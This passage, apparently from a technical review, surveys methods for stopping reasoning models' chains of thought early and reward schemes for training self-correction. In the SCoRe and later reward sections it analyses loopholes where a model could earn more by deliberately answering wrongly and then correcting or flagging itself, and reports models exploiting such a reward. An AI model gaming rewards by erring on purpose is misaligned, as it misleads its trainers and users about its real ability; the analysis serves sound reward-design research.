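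Finishing early also made the gpt-oss models more confident in their wrong answers. In 21–36% of the completed lower-effort runs, the model gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with at most 12% of the high-effort runs at the same length. A system that tries low effort first and repeats the question at high effort only when the model's confidence is low would probably miss many of these errors.

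## Stopping a chain of thought early

A reasoning model often keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer, so cutting the chain of thought short could save a lot of text. Scalena and colleagues' commitment boundaries suggest savings of up to 55%. But researchers find those boundaries by looking back at finished chains, while a stopping rule has to act as the model writes, before anyone knows whether the answer will change.

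### The parts of a stopping rule

Most stopping rules follow the same loop, which Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, set out in general form:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as every 128th token or the word "Wait".
2. The program measures a signal, such as the model's confidence in its current answer.
3. If the signal passes a threshold, the program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model writes its final answer.
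4. Otherwise, the model continues reasoning until the next checkpoint.

Many signals require a *trial answer*. The program gets one by forced answering on a copy of the unfinished chain, so the trial answer can't affect later reasoning in the original.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, collected trial answers from Qwen3-32B on a word problem. Darrell's and Allen's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the model had to work out Allen's age in ten years. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model's full chain of thought was 1,060 tokens long.

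| Tokens of reasoning | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

A rule that stops after two matching answers would stop at 128 tokens and give the wrong answer, 99, which is Allen's present age. Waiting for three matching answers would give the right one, but only 36 tokens before the model would have finished on its own.

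The checks also use tokens. Nguyen and colleagues therefore count

$$C = C_{\text{reasoning}} + C_{\text{final answer}} + C_{\text{checks}} + C_{\text{trial answers}}$$

In the ages problem, each trial answer took four or five tokens, so the rule that requires three would use about 1,057 tokens, compared with 1,065 without early stopping.

Rereading the chain can also cost money. A server that has stored its intermediate results can branch off a trial answer at almost no extra cost. Otherwise, the model has to reread everything so far for each trial answer, and again each time it resumes. In the ages problem, the rule that waits for three would reread 5,120 tokens of reasoning. If a reread token costs a quarter as much as a written one, a plausible price for an outside customer, the rereading costs as much as writing 1,280 more tokens, which is more than the whole chain contains.

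### Confidence in a trial answer

DEER, which Chenxu Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, stops when the model is confident enough in its trial answer. Tan and colleagues describe how it works. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction. The program then adds a phrase that makes the model write a trial answer, and averages the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ that the model gave to the answer's tokens. If the average exceeds a threshold, the model stops reasoning and answers. If not, the program removes the trial answer and the model continues. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026), in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, give the average as

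$$C = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n)^{1/n}$$

If "109" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90, the confidence is about 0.96. The model would stop at a threshold of 0.95 but continue at 0.97.

The results are very sensitive to this threshold. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested a variant of DEER that submits the trial answer itself. They ran it on competition maths problems with the models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B.

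| Confidence threshold | Tokens saved | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 20.8% | none |
| 0.995 | 28.2% | 0.3 points |
| 0.97 | 31.9% | 2.8 points |
| 0.90 | 42.6% | 11.4 points |

A threshold of 0.90 can let through answers that are much less than 90% likely to be right, because it applies to the probability the model assigns to an answer when it has to give one.

Xiang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Thinking Enough?*, found more evidence of this overconfidence. For Qwen3 models, DEER adds a second condition: the model must end its reasoning by itself after writing the trial answer. When Xiang and colleagues relied on confidence alone, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, fell. It was higher when they used only the second condition.

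### Entropy after the end-of-thinking marker

A program can also measure uncertainty without making the model write a whole trial answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, add the marker that ends the reasoning after each paragraph and look at the probabilities for the next token. They summarise these as the entropy:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

This is zero if the model is certain what to write next and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. It tends to start high and level off at about the point where the model's accuracy stops improving. The method therefore waits for the entropy to become steady, whatever its level. After each paragraph it updates a running mean $M$ and a running variance $V$:

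$$M \leftarrow (1-\alpha)M + \alpha H \qquad\quad V \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V + \alpha(H - M)^2$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, these depend mostly on the last five or so paragraphs. The model stops when $V$, corrected for its starting value, falls below a threshold.

On MATH-500 and the AIME 2025 competition problems, using entropy to decide when to stop took 12–22% fewer tokens than giving every question the same limit, with no loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, it worked about as well as using the model's confidence in a five-token trial answer, with a fifth of the computation. The entropy can also come from a different model. Wang and colleagues used a small Qwen model to decide when to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose probabilities they couldn't see.

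On questions the model can't solve, however, the entropy often never settles, so the model uses its whole token allowance. The best policy for nearly hopeless questions is instead to give up quickly. Wang and colleagues suggest adding a second rule that stops the model when it is making no progress.

### Agreement of repeated trial answers

A program can check whether the model's trial answers stay the same instead of measuring how sure the model is. This assumes that a model that keeps giving the same answer has probably finished working it out. Answer Convergence, by Xin Liu and Lu Wang, stops the reasoning when consecutive trial answers agree. Dynasor, by Yichao Fu and colleagues, also looks for words such as "wait" that suggest doubt.

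Mo and colleagues tested this idea with 3,520 rules. They varied how many recent trial answers the rule looks at (from 1 to 30), what share of them must agree, how often the program collects one, and how much reasoning must come first. Every rule ran on the same stored chains, so none could change the reasoning. The chains covered two models, three sets of maths problems and three random seeds, for 18 combinations.

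The researchers set three standards in advance. The strictest allowed a loss of at most 1 percentage point of accuracy and required a saving of at least 10% of tokens. The other two allowed a loss of 2 points for a saving of at least 20%, and 3.5 points for at least 30%. A rule also had to save tokens in most of the 18 combinations. No agreement rule met any of these standards. Forty rules lost no more than a point, but the best of those saved only 0.2% of tokens. DEER met all three standards. At a saving of 28% of tokens, DEER lost 0.5 points of accuracy, while the best agreement rule lost 6.0.

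An agreement rule fails on problem 68 in MATH-500. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the trial answer 37 ten times in a row, at intervals of 64 tokens. A rule that needs three matching answers would have stopped at token 256 and returned 37, but the model reached the right answer, 46, when it was allowed to continue. Requiring eight matching answers wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

On another problem, the trial answer was 0 for 27 consecutive checks, nearly half the chain, before the model worked out the correct value of −24/25. On a third, the model had to say what fraction of 2 feet is 3 inches. For more than two-thirds of the chain its trial answer was "D", although the question had no lettered options.

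These answers look like the placeholders that Wang and Zhu found when they forced answers early. To test this, Mo and colleagues asked for the answer in two different wordings at the same points in the same chains. The two wordings produced different answers 54% of the time in the first tenth of a chain, compared with 16% in the final third. Neither wording was noticeably more accurate, so the early answers depended heavily on the wording. Two people also examined 134 cases from an earlier run in which the trial answers had agreed on a wrong answer, and judged that the model had really settled on it in only about a quarter of them.

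In this comparison, the program asked for a trial answer every 128 tokens. Requiring more matching answers before stopping helps, but it removes most of the savings.

| Matching answers required | Stops on an answer the model later abandoned | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.3% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 33.7% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 20.5% | 59.7% |
| 12 | 10.6% | 32.0% |
| 24 | 7.0% | 12.9% |
| 30 | 7.2% | 8.2% |

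The rule that required 12 matching answers stopped the chain of thought 216 times on an answer that the model would have abandoned if it had continued. In 155 of these cases, stopping kept the model from correcting a wrong answer. In 45, both the early answer and the later one were wrong, and in 16, stopping kept the model from changing a right answer to a wrong one.

Some of this imbalance is unavoidable because most of the chains ended with a right answer, which left more right answers to lose than to gain. The count also leaves out chains that ran into the token limit. If those count as wrong, since the user would get no answer, the number of saved answers rises from 16 to 57.

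The failure of all 3,520 rules also depends partly on how Mo and colleagues averaged their results. They gave each of the 18 combinations equal weight, although some had only six or eight problems in the data used for selection. If every problem counts equally instead, still no rule passes, but one saves 9.1%, just short of the required 10%, while losing no more than a point. The comparison with DEER is stronger evidence against agreement because it used the same problems and weighting for both methods.

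DEER differs from the agreement rules in both what it measures and when it prompts the model for a trial answer, so the researchers also varied each separately. Among rules that lost no more than a point of accuracy, those measuring agreement saved at most 3.9% of tokens at DEER's checkpoints. Those measuring confidence saved up to 13.9% at regular intervals and 28.3% at DEER's checkpoints. So DEER's timing saves tokens, but its advantage in accuracy comes from measuring confidence.

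### Why repetition is weak evidence

Agreement is much better evidence when it comes from separate attempts. Suppose a model gets a question right 70% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If three independent attempts agree, the chance that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} = 93\%$$

If the three answers come from one chain and the later ones repeat the first, the chance is still 70%. Real trial answers fall between these extremes. The model may add useful reasoning between answers, but each answer draws on nearly all the same text as the one before, so an error in that text may appear in all of them.

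Agreement among trial answers becomes more informative towards the end of a chain. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on MATH-500, Mo and colleagues found that the answer was right 90.4% of the time when the last five trial answers agreed. When three trial answers first agreed without any sign of doubt, they were right only 50.5% of the time. A stopping rule acts on the first agreement, so it can't use the more reliable evidence from the end of the chain.

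### Steps that repeat earlier steps

PUMA, the method that Min and colleagues propose, looks at the reasoning before it looks at the answer. A small model converts each step of the chain into a list of numbers that represents its content. The researchers trained it to give similar lists to steps that repeat each other and different lists to steps that make progress. If $f(r_t)$ is the list for step $t$, the redundancy score is the cosine similarity between that step and the one before:

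$$s_t = \cos\big(f(r_{t-1}), f(r_t)\big)$$

When the score exceeds 0.35, PUMA prompts the model for a trial answer. It stops the chain only if the model's confidence is above 0.98, the trial answer is the same at the next redundant step, and confidence hasn't fallen by more than 0.03 in between. PUMA also has a fallback for chains that repeat themselves. Once a chain passes 50 steps, PUMA stops it after a run of redundant steps if the best trial answer so far had a confidence of at least 0.8.

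Min and colleagues compared PUMA with other methods on the same models and five sets of maths and science questions. A negative saving means the method used more tokens than the full chain.

| Method | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Nemotron-Nano-8B: accuracy | Tokens saved | Qwen3-30B: accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 58.0% | 0% | 64.3% | 0% | 81.7% | 0% |
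| Answer Convergence | 35.1% | 81.9% | 21.9% | 83.7% | 23.2% | 90.9% |
| Dynasor | 45.9% | 36.6% | 58.3% | −4.7% | 79.7% | 3.0% |
| DEER | 57.9% | 21.5% | 61.2% | −30.7% | 81.3% | 22.4% |
| PUMA | 60.2% | 35.6% | 64.7% | 20.1% | 82.5% | 28.2% |

DEER's extra tokens on the Nemotron model came mostly from GPQA-Diamond, the graduate-level science questions, where rejected trial answers helped to quadruple the total.

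The averages overstate PUMA's gains in accuracy over the full chain, because they weight all five question sets equally and two of the sets have only 30 problems each. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the whole gain came from those two sets. On the three larger sets, PUMA matched the full chain or scored up to two points lower. The savings are more reliable because their averages give more weight to the larger sets.

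Checking that trial answers match helps this method, but it isn't enough on its own. Without the check, the smallest model's accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Without the redundancy detector, accuracy fell by 4.1 points and the model wrote 3.3 times as many trial answers.

The fallback mostly ended chains that would have reached a wrong answer. It therefore partly provides something Wang and colleagues' method lacks, a way to stop when the model is making no progress on a question.

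### Asking the model whether it has thought enough

All these methods work best when answers are short. A trial answer to a programming task may be hundreds of tokens long, and an essay question has no single answer to compare. Xiang and colleagues therefore have the model judge its reasoning instead. Their method, DTSR, runs a check when the model writes a phrase such as "Wait" or "But let me", provided at least 64 tokens have passed since the last check. The model receives the question and the reasoning so far in a fresh prompt, and is asked to score the reasoning's sufficiency from 0 to 100. It stops reasoning only if the score is 100. On one maths problem, Qwen3-14B scored its reasoning 75 at the first check and 100 at the fourth.

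Xiang and colleagues tested DTSR and DEER on five sets of maths and science questions.

| Model | Full chain: accuracy | Tokens | DEER: accuracy | Tokens | DTSR: accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 6,510 | 79.3% | 4,532 | 81.0% | 4,428 |
| Qwen3-14B | 84.4% | 5,761 | 83.0% | 4,367 | 84.8% | 3,748 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.7% | 5,638 | 83.1% | 4,318 | 84.6% | 4,010 |

When Xiang and colleagues asked for the score in the middle of the reasoning instead of in a fresh prompt, Qwen3-14B wrote 45% more tokens on MATH-500 and was slightly less accurate. This fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that a model favours an answer it recognises as its own, although Xiang and colleagues didn't test that explanation directly.

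A fresh prompt prevents the server from reusing its stored results, so Nguyen and colleagues tested the version that asks mid-reasoning. It did badly on some newer models. On maths and science questions, Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy fell from 80.2% to 52.9%. The better results for Qwen3 came from different models and a different method, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

### Probes that predict when to stop

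A probe lets the program decide when to stop without a trial answer. ProbeConf, as Tan and colleagues call it, trains a small network to predict whether the model's current answer is right. Other methods train a probe to predict whether the reasoning is complete or whether the final answer has already appeared.

Probes take little compute to run but may not work on material unlike their training data. Nguyen and colleagues trained two such methods, Thought Calibration and TERMINATOR, on maths problems and tested them on maths, science, code and factual questions. On maths and science, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 82.4% with its full chain, 66.1% with Thought Calibration, 45.0% with TERMINATOR and 38.1% with no reasoning. But the results varied greatly between models and tasks. On programming tasks with the small model Gemma 4 E4B, Thought Calibration lost only 2.8 points and had the best trade-off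 between accuracy and tokens of any method tested.

A stopping rule's performance also depends on what it is trained to predict. A rule trained to predict whether the current answer is right will keep a model thinking when its answer is wrong, even if the final answer would also be wrong and stopping would do no harm. Dong and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict whether stopping would turn a right final answer into a wrong one. This is closer to the principle that more thought is worthwhile only if it has a good chance of improving the answer. Their rule, LearnStop, uses the trial answers and the text rather than activations. On maths problems with Qwen3 models, it saved 3.6 to 9.7 percentage points more tokens than the same classifier trained to predict whether the current answer was right. It saved less on three of the other 11 combinations of model and task.

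### What average accuracy hides

Two stopping rules can have the same average accuracy but make different mistakes. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly with its full chain of thought. One rule might get the same 80 right. Another might get ten of those wrong but ten others right, by stopping before the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The second rule gives ten users wrong answers that the model would have corrected with its full chain.

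Dong and colleagues call the share of questions lost in this way the *lost-correct risk*. Average accuracy shows only the difference between these losses and any gains, as it does for reflection.

When set to stop a chain after 12 matching answers, Mo and colleagues' rule changed 155 of 3,420 answers from right to wrong and 57 from wrong to right, counting chains that hit the token limit as wrong. The losses were 4.5% of all answers, but the gains offset some of them, so average accuracy fell by 2.9 points.

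The questions lost to early stopping are the ones on which the model starts with a wrong answer and later corrects it, so they are where a long chain of thought is most useful. A stopping rule can do well on average because most questions are easy, while removing much of the benefit of using a reasoning model on the difficult ones.

Stopping early protects some right answers. Nguyen and colleagues took cases where one method had stopped on a right answer and checked how often answers the model was forced to give later in the same chain were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.8% for gpt-oss-20b on competition maths to 20.6% for another model on a set of factual questions. Some of these reversals were random variation between attempts. When the researchers sampled eight answers at each of many random points, accuracy fell from earlier to later points by only about 1.2 percentage points more than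 chance would explain. For most methods, though, the most common cause of failure was stopping too early.

### What a fair test has to report

A test should compare each stopping rule with a fixed token limit as well as with the full chain. Dong and colleagues compared a fixed limit with LearnStop on 15 combinations of model and task. While losing at most about 5% of questions, the fixed limit saved 20.5% of tokens on average and LearnStop saved 22.7%, but the better method varied. With Qwen3-32B, LearnStop saved more on school maths (50.6% against 33.6%), while the fixed limit saved more on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions (33.4% against 19.2%).

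Stopping when trial answers agreed saved less than the fixed limit in 14 of the 15 combinations. Letting the procedure choose among agreement, confidence, entropy and sudden jumps in confidence did worse than the fixed limit in 13. Dong and colleagues asked for trial answers at set points rather than at words such as "Wait", so they didn't test DEER itself. But their results mean that doing better than the agreement rule, as DEER did, isn't enough to show that a rule is worth using.

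On MMLU-Pro, the fixed limit's advantage came from questions that the model would get wrong anyway. The limit cuts off every long chain on these questions without risking a right answer. A test that leaves out unsolvable questions therefore favours more complicated rules, and Wang and colleagues' results on GPQA-Diamond leave them out.

The test should also choose its threshold on different questions from the ones it reports. Mo and colleagues found 478 agreement rules that met their strictest standard on one part of the data, and none of them met it on the part set aside for choosing a rule. Dong and colleagues use a statistical test to guard against this. If a rule loses $k$ of $n$ sample questions, it passes a 5% limit only if

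$$P\big(\text{Binomial}(n,\, 0.05) \le k\big) \le 0.05$$

A stopping rule tested on 99 sample questions passes if it loses at most one, because a rule with a true loss rate of 5% would lose so few only 4% of the time. A rule that loses two fails, because a rule with that 5% loss rate would lose two or fewer 12% of the time.

A stopping rule that works on one kind of question may not work on another. When Dong and colleagues applied rules tuned on one set of questions to a different set, the rules exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 cases. Retuning them on the new questions fixed this. In some of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, stopping early was worse than not reasoning at all. On factual questions, Qwen3.5-4B scored 56.9% with its full chain, 52.4% with no reasoning and 46.5% when DEER stopped the chain early.

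Calculations of savings should count every token the method uses and, if possible, the time it takes. When Dong and colleagues ran their rules on a server that reused its stored results, response times fell in proportion to the number of tokens. Min and colleagues found that two models took longer with DEER than with their full chains, even though DEER reduced the number of tokens for at least one of them.

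A model stopped early may continue reasoning in its answer, as it may when it skips the reasoning altogether. Nguyen and colleagues tested for this crudely, by searching final answers for words such as "wait" or "hmm". When they stopped Qwen3.5-4B early in its chain, nearly half of its answers contained such words, while almost none of gpt-oss-20b's did.

A model that stops early may give a right answer that its chain of thought doesn't yet support. Nguyen and colleagues had another language model score, on a scale from 10 to 100, how well the reasoning justified each answer. For Qwen3.5-9B's right answers to one set of factual questions, the average was 93.7 with the full chain and 27 points lower with DEER. In these cases, stopping early doesn't affect someone who only wants the answer, but it leaves much less evidence for someone who reads the reasoning to check it.

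## Rewards for revising an answer

Developers can try to train a model to revise well instead of interrupting it or adding "Wait" to its reasoning. They usually use reinforcement learning, which makes a model's higher-scoring attempts more likely. In maths and coding, a program can score each attempt by checking the final answer. But that score doesn't reflect how the model reached the answer, so some researchers also reward the revision.

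### What a final-answer reward leaves out

Suppose three chains of thought all end with the right answer, 12. In the first, the model works out 12 and repeats it twice. In the second, it gets 10, finds a mistake and changes the answer to 12. In the third, it gets 12, switches to 10 for no good reason, and switches back. Each chain earns one point, so training reinforces all three equally, although only the second contains a useful correction.

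Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied rewards for revision in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* by having a model attempt each question twice. After every first attempt, right or wrong, they gave the model the same instruction to correct the error if there was one, so it had to judge for itself whether its answer was wrong. When they rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow. The model soon learned to keep its first answer most of the time.

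A model can learn to get its second attempt right either by correcting mistakes in the first, or by getting the first right and copying it. Both strategies earn full reward on the training questions, but only learning to correct mistakes helps when the model's first answer to a new question is wrong.

### Imitating corrected examples

A simpler approach is to collect examples of successful corrections and train the model to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues tried this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024. One set contained the model's own successful corrections, and another paired a wrong attempt with a separate right attempt at the same problem. They also made a version of each set that included cases where both attempts were right. They tested the models on 500 maths problems.

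| Training examples | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Corrected | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right attempts paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right answers kept | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

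The last two columns are shares of all the problems. A model trained only on successful corrections, where the first answer is always wrong, changed even more right answers to wrong ones than before. Adding examples whose first answer was right fixed that, but the model then corrected few or no wrong answers. In the last row, the second attempt never changed whether the answer was right.

During training on paired attempts, the model also got better at correcting the original model's errors but worse at correcting its own, which had changed as it learned. The same thing happened with code. After training on pairs, the model could repair 59.8% of another model's faulty programs, up from 47.3%, but its second attempts at its own programs were slightly worse than its first.

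### Two stages and a bonus

SCoRe, Kumar and colleagues' method, trains the model on its own current mistakes in two stages. In the first stage, only the second attempt earns a reward, and a penalty keeps first attempts close to the original model's. The model therefore can't raise its score much by improving the first attempt, and has to learn to do something different in the second.

The second stage rewards both attempts. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. The first attempt earns $r_1$, and the second earns

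$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1)$$

with $\alpha$ set to 10. The bonus is zero if both attempts are right or both are wrong.

On the 500 maths problems, the trained model got 60.0% right on the first attempt and 64.4% on the second. In one case, it had to find the remainder when 4 × 6 × 8 is divided by 7. It first multiplied the numbers to get 192 and wrongly gave the remainder as 1. On the second attempt, it replaced the 8 with 1, its remainder when divided by 7, before multiplying, and got the right answer, 3.

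Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points, from a loss of 11.2 on the second attempt to a gain of 4.4. Nearly all of this improvement, 14.4 points, came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the other 1.2 came from correcting more wrong answers. Users of the original model could have avoided the loss by not asking for a second attempt. SCoRe's final answers were 11.8 points more accurate than the original model's first answers, with 7.4 points from better first answers and 4.4 from revision.

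On coding problems, all of the improvement came from revision. The first attempt was right 52.4% of the time, slightly less than the original model's 53.7%, but the second was right 64.6% of the time.

The evidence that each part of SCoRe is necessary is weaker. Final accuracy on the maths problems was 61.4% without the first stage and 62.6% without the bonus. The model trained without the bonus solved only nine fewer problems than the one trained with the full method.

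### When a wrong first answer pays

If training credited the whole two-attempt exchange with the sum of its rewards, the model would earn

$$r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1) = (1-\alpha)\,r_1 + (1+\alpha)\,r_2$$

| First attempt | Second attempt | Total | Total if α = 0.5 | Total if α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 + α | 1.5 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 − α | 0.5 | −9 |
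| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once α exceeds 1, a model that knows the answer gets more reward by first answering wrongly and then correcting itself. With α at 10, it would get more reward on average even if the second attempt succeeded only one time in five, because the expected reward, a fifth of 11, is still more than 2.

SCoRe closes this loophole by crediting each attempt separately. The first attempt's text gets credit only for $r_1$, so a wrong first answer gets no reward even if the second is right. SCoRe also penalises drift from the original model, though on maths problems this penalty is ten times weaker in the second stage than in the first. First-attempt accuracy on maths rose, which suggests that the model wasn't making mistakes on purpose.

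Separate credit also changes what the bonus does. $r_1$ is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt. If the first attempt was wrong, a right second attempt earns 11 and a wrong one earns 0. If the first attempt was right, a right second attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns −10. The difference is 11 in both cases, so, averaged over many samples, training with the bonus pushes the second attempt towards the right answer in the same way as training with $r_2$ alone, but 11 times as hard. The bonus makes second attempts count for more in training without favouring corrections over confirmations of a right answer.

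Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80% of the second attempt's reward, with α at 1, and the model went back to not correcting itself. The first attempt's credit is then $0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2$, so a correct first answer still increases it. With α at 10, the credit would be $-7\,r_1 + 8.8\,r_2$, and the model could again earn more by getting the first answer wrong and then correcting it.

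### Charging for revisions

In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (Han, Di and colleagues, 2026), the model writes an answer, then a critique that ends in T for "correct" or F for "incorrect". It stops after a T and must write a revised answer after an F.

The last stage of training gives one point for a right final answer and adds a revision reward. The researchers rank the possible revisions from best to worst as correcting a wrong answer, replacing it with another wrong one, needlessly revising a right one, and making a right one wrong. In practice, they gave the last two the same value.

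| First answer and outcome | Revision reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Right, not revised | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, corrected | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong, revised but still wrong | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Right, needlessly revised | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right, spoiled | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Wrong, not revised | 0 | 0 |

The totals exclude a reward for following the format. A model earns 0.9 if it deliberately gives a wrong answer and then corrects it, but 1 if its first answer is right, so it has no incentive to err on purpose. It would have one if the reward for a correction were even slightly above zero.

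These values can instead make the model revise too little. Suppose it knows that its answer is wrong and has a chance $p$ of fixing it. Revising earns $1.2p - 0.3$ on average, which is better than leaving the error alone only if $p$ is above 25%. Below that, the model does better by not revising, but the format then requires it to mark the wrong answer as correct, so this stage no longer rewards honest marking. If the model isn't sure whether it made a mistake, and it fixes half its errors and never spoils a right answer, it should revise only when it is at least 62.5% sure that its first answer is wrong.

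An earlier stage of training also has a loophole, because the model can earn reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and marking it wrong. This stage rewards the model for a right first answer and for correctly marking that answer as right (T) or wrong (F). With one point for each, a right answer marked T earns 2 and a wrong answer marked F earns 1. Han and colleagues also tried halving the reward for a right answer, so a right answer marked T earned 1.5, but a deliberately wrong answer marked F still guaranteed 1. With the halved reward, deliberate errors would earn more on average on any question where the model was less than two-thirds sure of being right.

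With those weights, a 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five sets of maths problems fell from 26% to 13%. Han and colleagues conclude that the reward for accuracy has to dominate. Deliberate errors would explain the size of the drop, but the weaker incentive to be right might also explain it.

The full method did somewhat better than ordinary reinforcement learning on eight sets of questions. Average accuracy with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was 48.0%, compared with 46.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The corresponding figures were 39.8% and 39.0% with a smaller Qwen model, and 34.3% and 31.6% with a Llama model. The clearest improvement was in judging answers, as the larger Qwen model correctly judged its own maths answers 87% of the time after the earlier stage, up from 56%.

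The last stage raised the larger Qwen model's average by 4.1 points, but that stage trained both the first answer and the revision, so it is hard to tell whether revision improved.

### Learning from its own objections

A model also has to learn when not to revise. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) train a model that answers a question, then argues against its answer in a separate conversation, even if the answer seems right. The model then returns to the first conversation, judges whether the objection's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. Training doesn't reinforce the objections, so it doesn't reward the model for making them weak.

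Leaving out penalties for bad formatting, the reward is

$$R = w\,c_{\text{final}} + 0.4\,c_{\text{ruling}} + c_{\text{first}} - 0.5\,(\text{capitulation} + \text{stubbornness})$$

Each $c$ is 1 if that part is correct and 0 otherwise. Capitulation is 1 if the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. Stubbornness is 1 if the first answer was wrong, the objection contained the right one, and the final answer is still wrong. The weight $w$ is 2 if the first answer and the objection's answer are both wrong, and 1 otherwise.

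Because the two penalties are equal, if either the model or the objection is right, choosing the right side earns 1.9 points more than choosing the wrong one, whichever side that is. The model should therefore back the answer it thinks more likely. Without the penalty for stubbornness, it should keep its own answer even when that answer is only 43% likely to be right.

The model gains nothing from a deliberate error here either, but the margin is thin. With a correct ruling, the model earns 2.4 for keeping a right answer and 1.4 for swapping a wrong answer for the objection's right one. If its answer and the objection's are both wrong and it still finds the right one, it also earns 2.4. A weight $w$ above 2 would make this last route better than being right from the start. Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing models exploit such a reward during development.

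The researchers tested the method on 327 questions with objections from 17 models.

| Model | Kept a right answer against a wrong objection | Accepted a right objection to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, original | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained | 89.5% | 55.4% |

The original Gemma accepted most objections, good or bad. The original Qwen accepted most of the good ones but also 47% of the bad ones. The trained models accepted far fewer bad ones but also rejected nearly half of the good ones.

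To separate better first answers from better decisions, Abbasloo and Cheng sort the questions by whether the model and the objection were right. If $\pi_m$ is the share of questions in group $m$ and $a_m$ is the model's final accuracy there, the total change in accuracy is

$$\sum_m (\pi_m^{\text{new}} - \pi_m^{\text{old}})\,a_m^{\text{old}} + \sum_m \pi_m^{\text{new}}\,(a_m^{\text{new}} - a_m^{\text{old}})$$

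The first sum is the gain from starting in easier situations, mainly because the first answer is right more often. The second is the gain from handling the same situations better. The two gains were 1.3 and 11.1 points for Qwen3-8B, and 0.5 and 14.8 points for Gemma.

Switching less often explains only part of the second gain. When the researchers biased the original Gemma model's final answers so that it switched as rarely as the trained one, it still scored 4.4 to 7.5 points lower. The reward for a correct ruling seems mostly to have made the model keep its answers more often. Given the same objections, the model trained with this reward kept 6.2 points more of its right answers but accepted 7.6 points fewer right objections.

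Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe, using the same α of 10 and separate credit for each attempt. The change due to better or worse decisions was −1.3 points for Qwen and 0.2 for Gemma. This suggests that learning to recheck an answer doesn't teach a model to defend it. SCoRe wasn't designed to teach that, since its training includes a neutral request to look again and no opposing argument.

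After training, self-disagreement no longer lowered accuracy across nine public benchmarks, but it hardly raised it. The original Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 53.3% on first answers to 50.0% after it generated an objection, while the trained model's went from 55.6% to 55.9%. Someone who never challenges the model would benefit only from the better first answers.

Qwen improved by 2.7 points on these benchmarks when it learned from objections that ignored what it had written, compared with 5.9 points for objections that addressed it. Objections from a larger model gave 5.1 points, so a stronger opponent wasn't necessary.

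### Correcting a single step

A model that checks its work only at the end may have built many lines on an early mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) trains models to correct mistakes partway through an answer. Suppose a model has written that 48 ÷ 6 = 9. Its next line might be "so each child gets 9 sweets", or it might be "wait, that's wrong, 48 ÷ 6 = 8". Training makes the second more likely relative to the first.

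The method uses *direct preference optimisation*, which learns from pairs of texts without a separate scoring step. If $c$ is the correction, $s$ is the line that carries on with the mistake, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(k\log\frac{\pi(c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(c)} - k\log\frac{\pi(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $k$ sets the strength of the preference. The model reads the wrong step as input but does not learn to write it, so this training does not teach it to make mistakes.

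Before this stage, the researchers train the model on pairs of right and wrong next steps, with no corrections. The first stage alone raised the average accuracy of seven models by 1.4 percentage points, and both stages together raised it by 2.3. More than half the gain therefore came from training that didn't involve revision.

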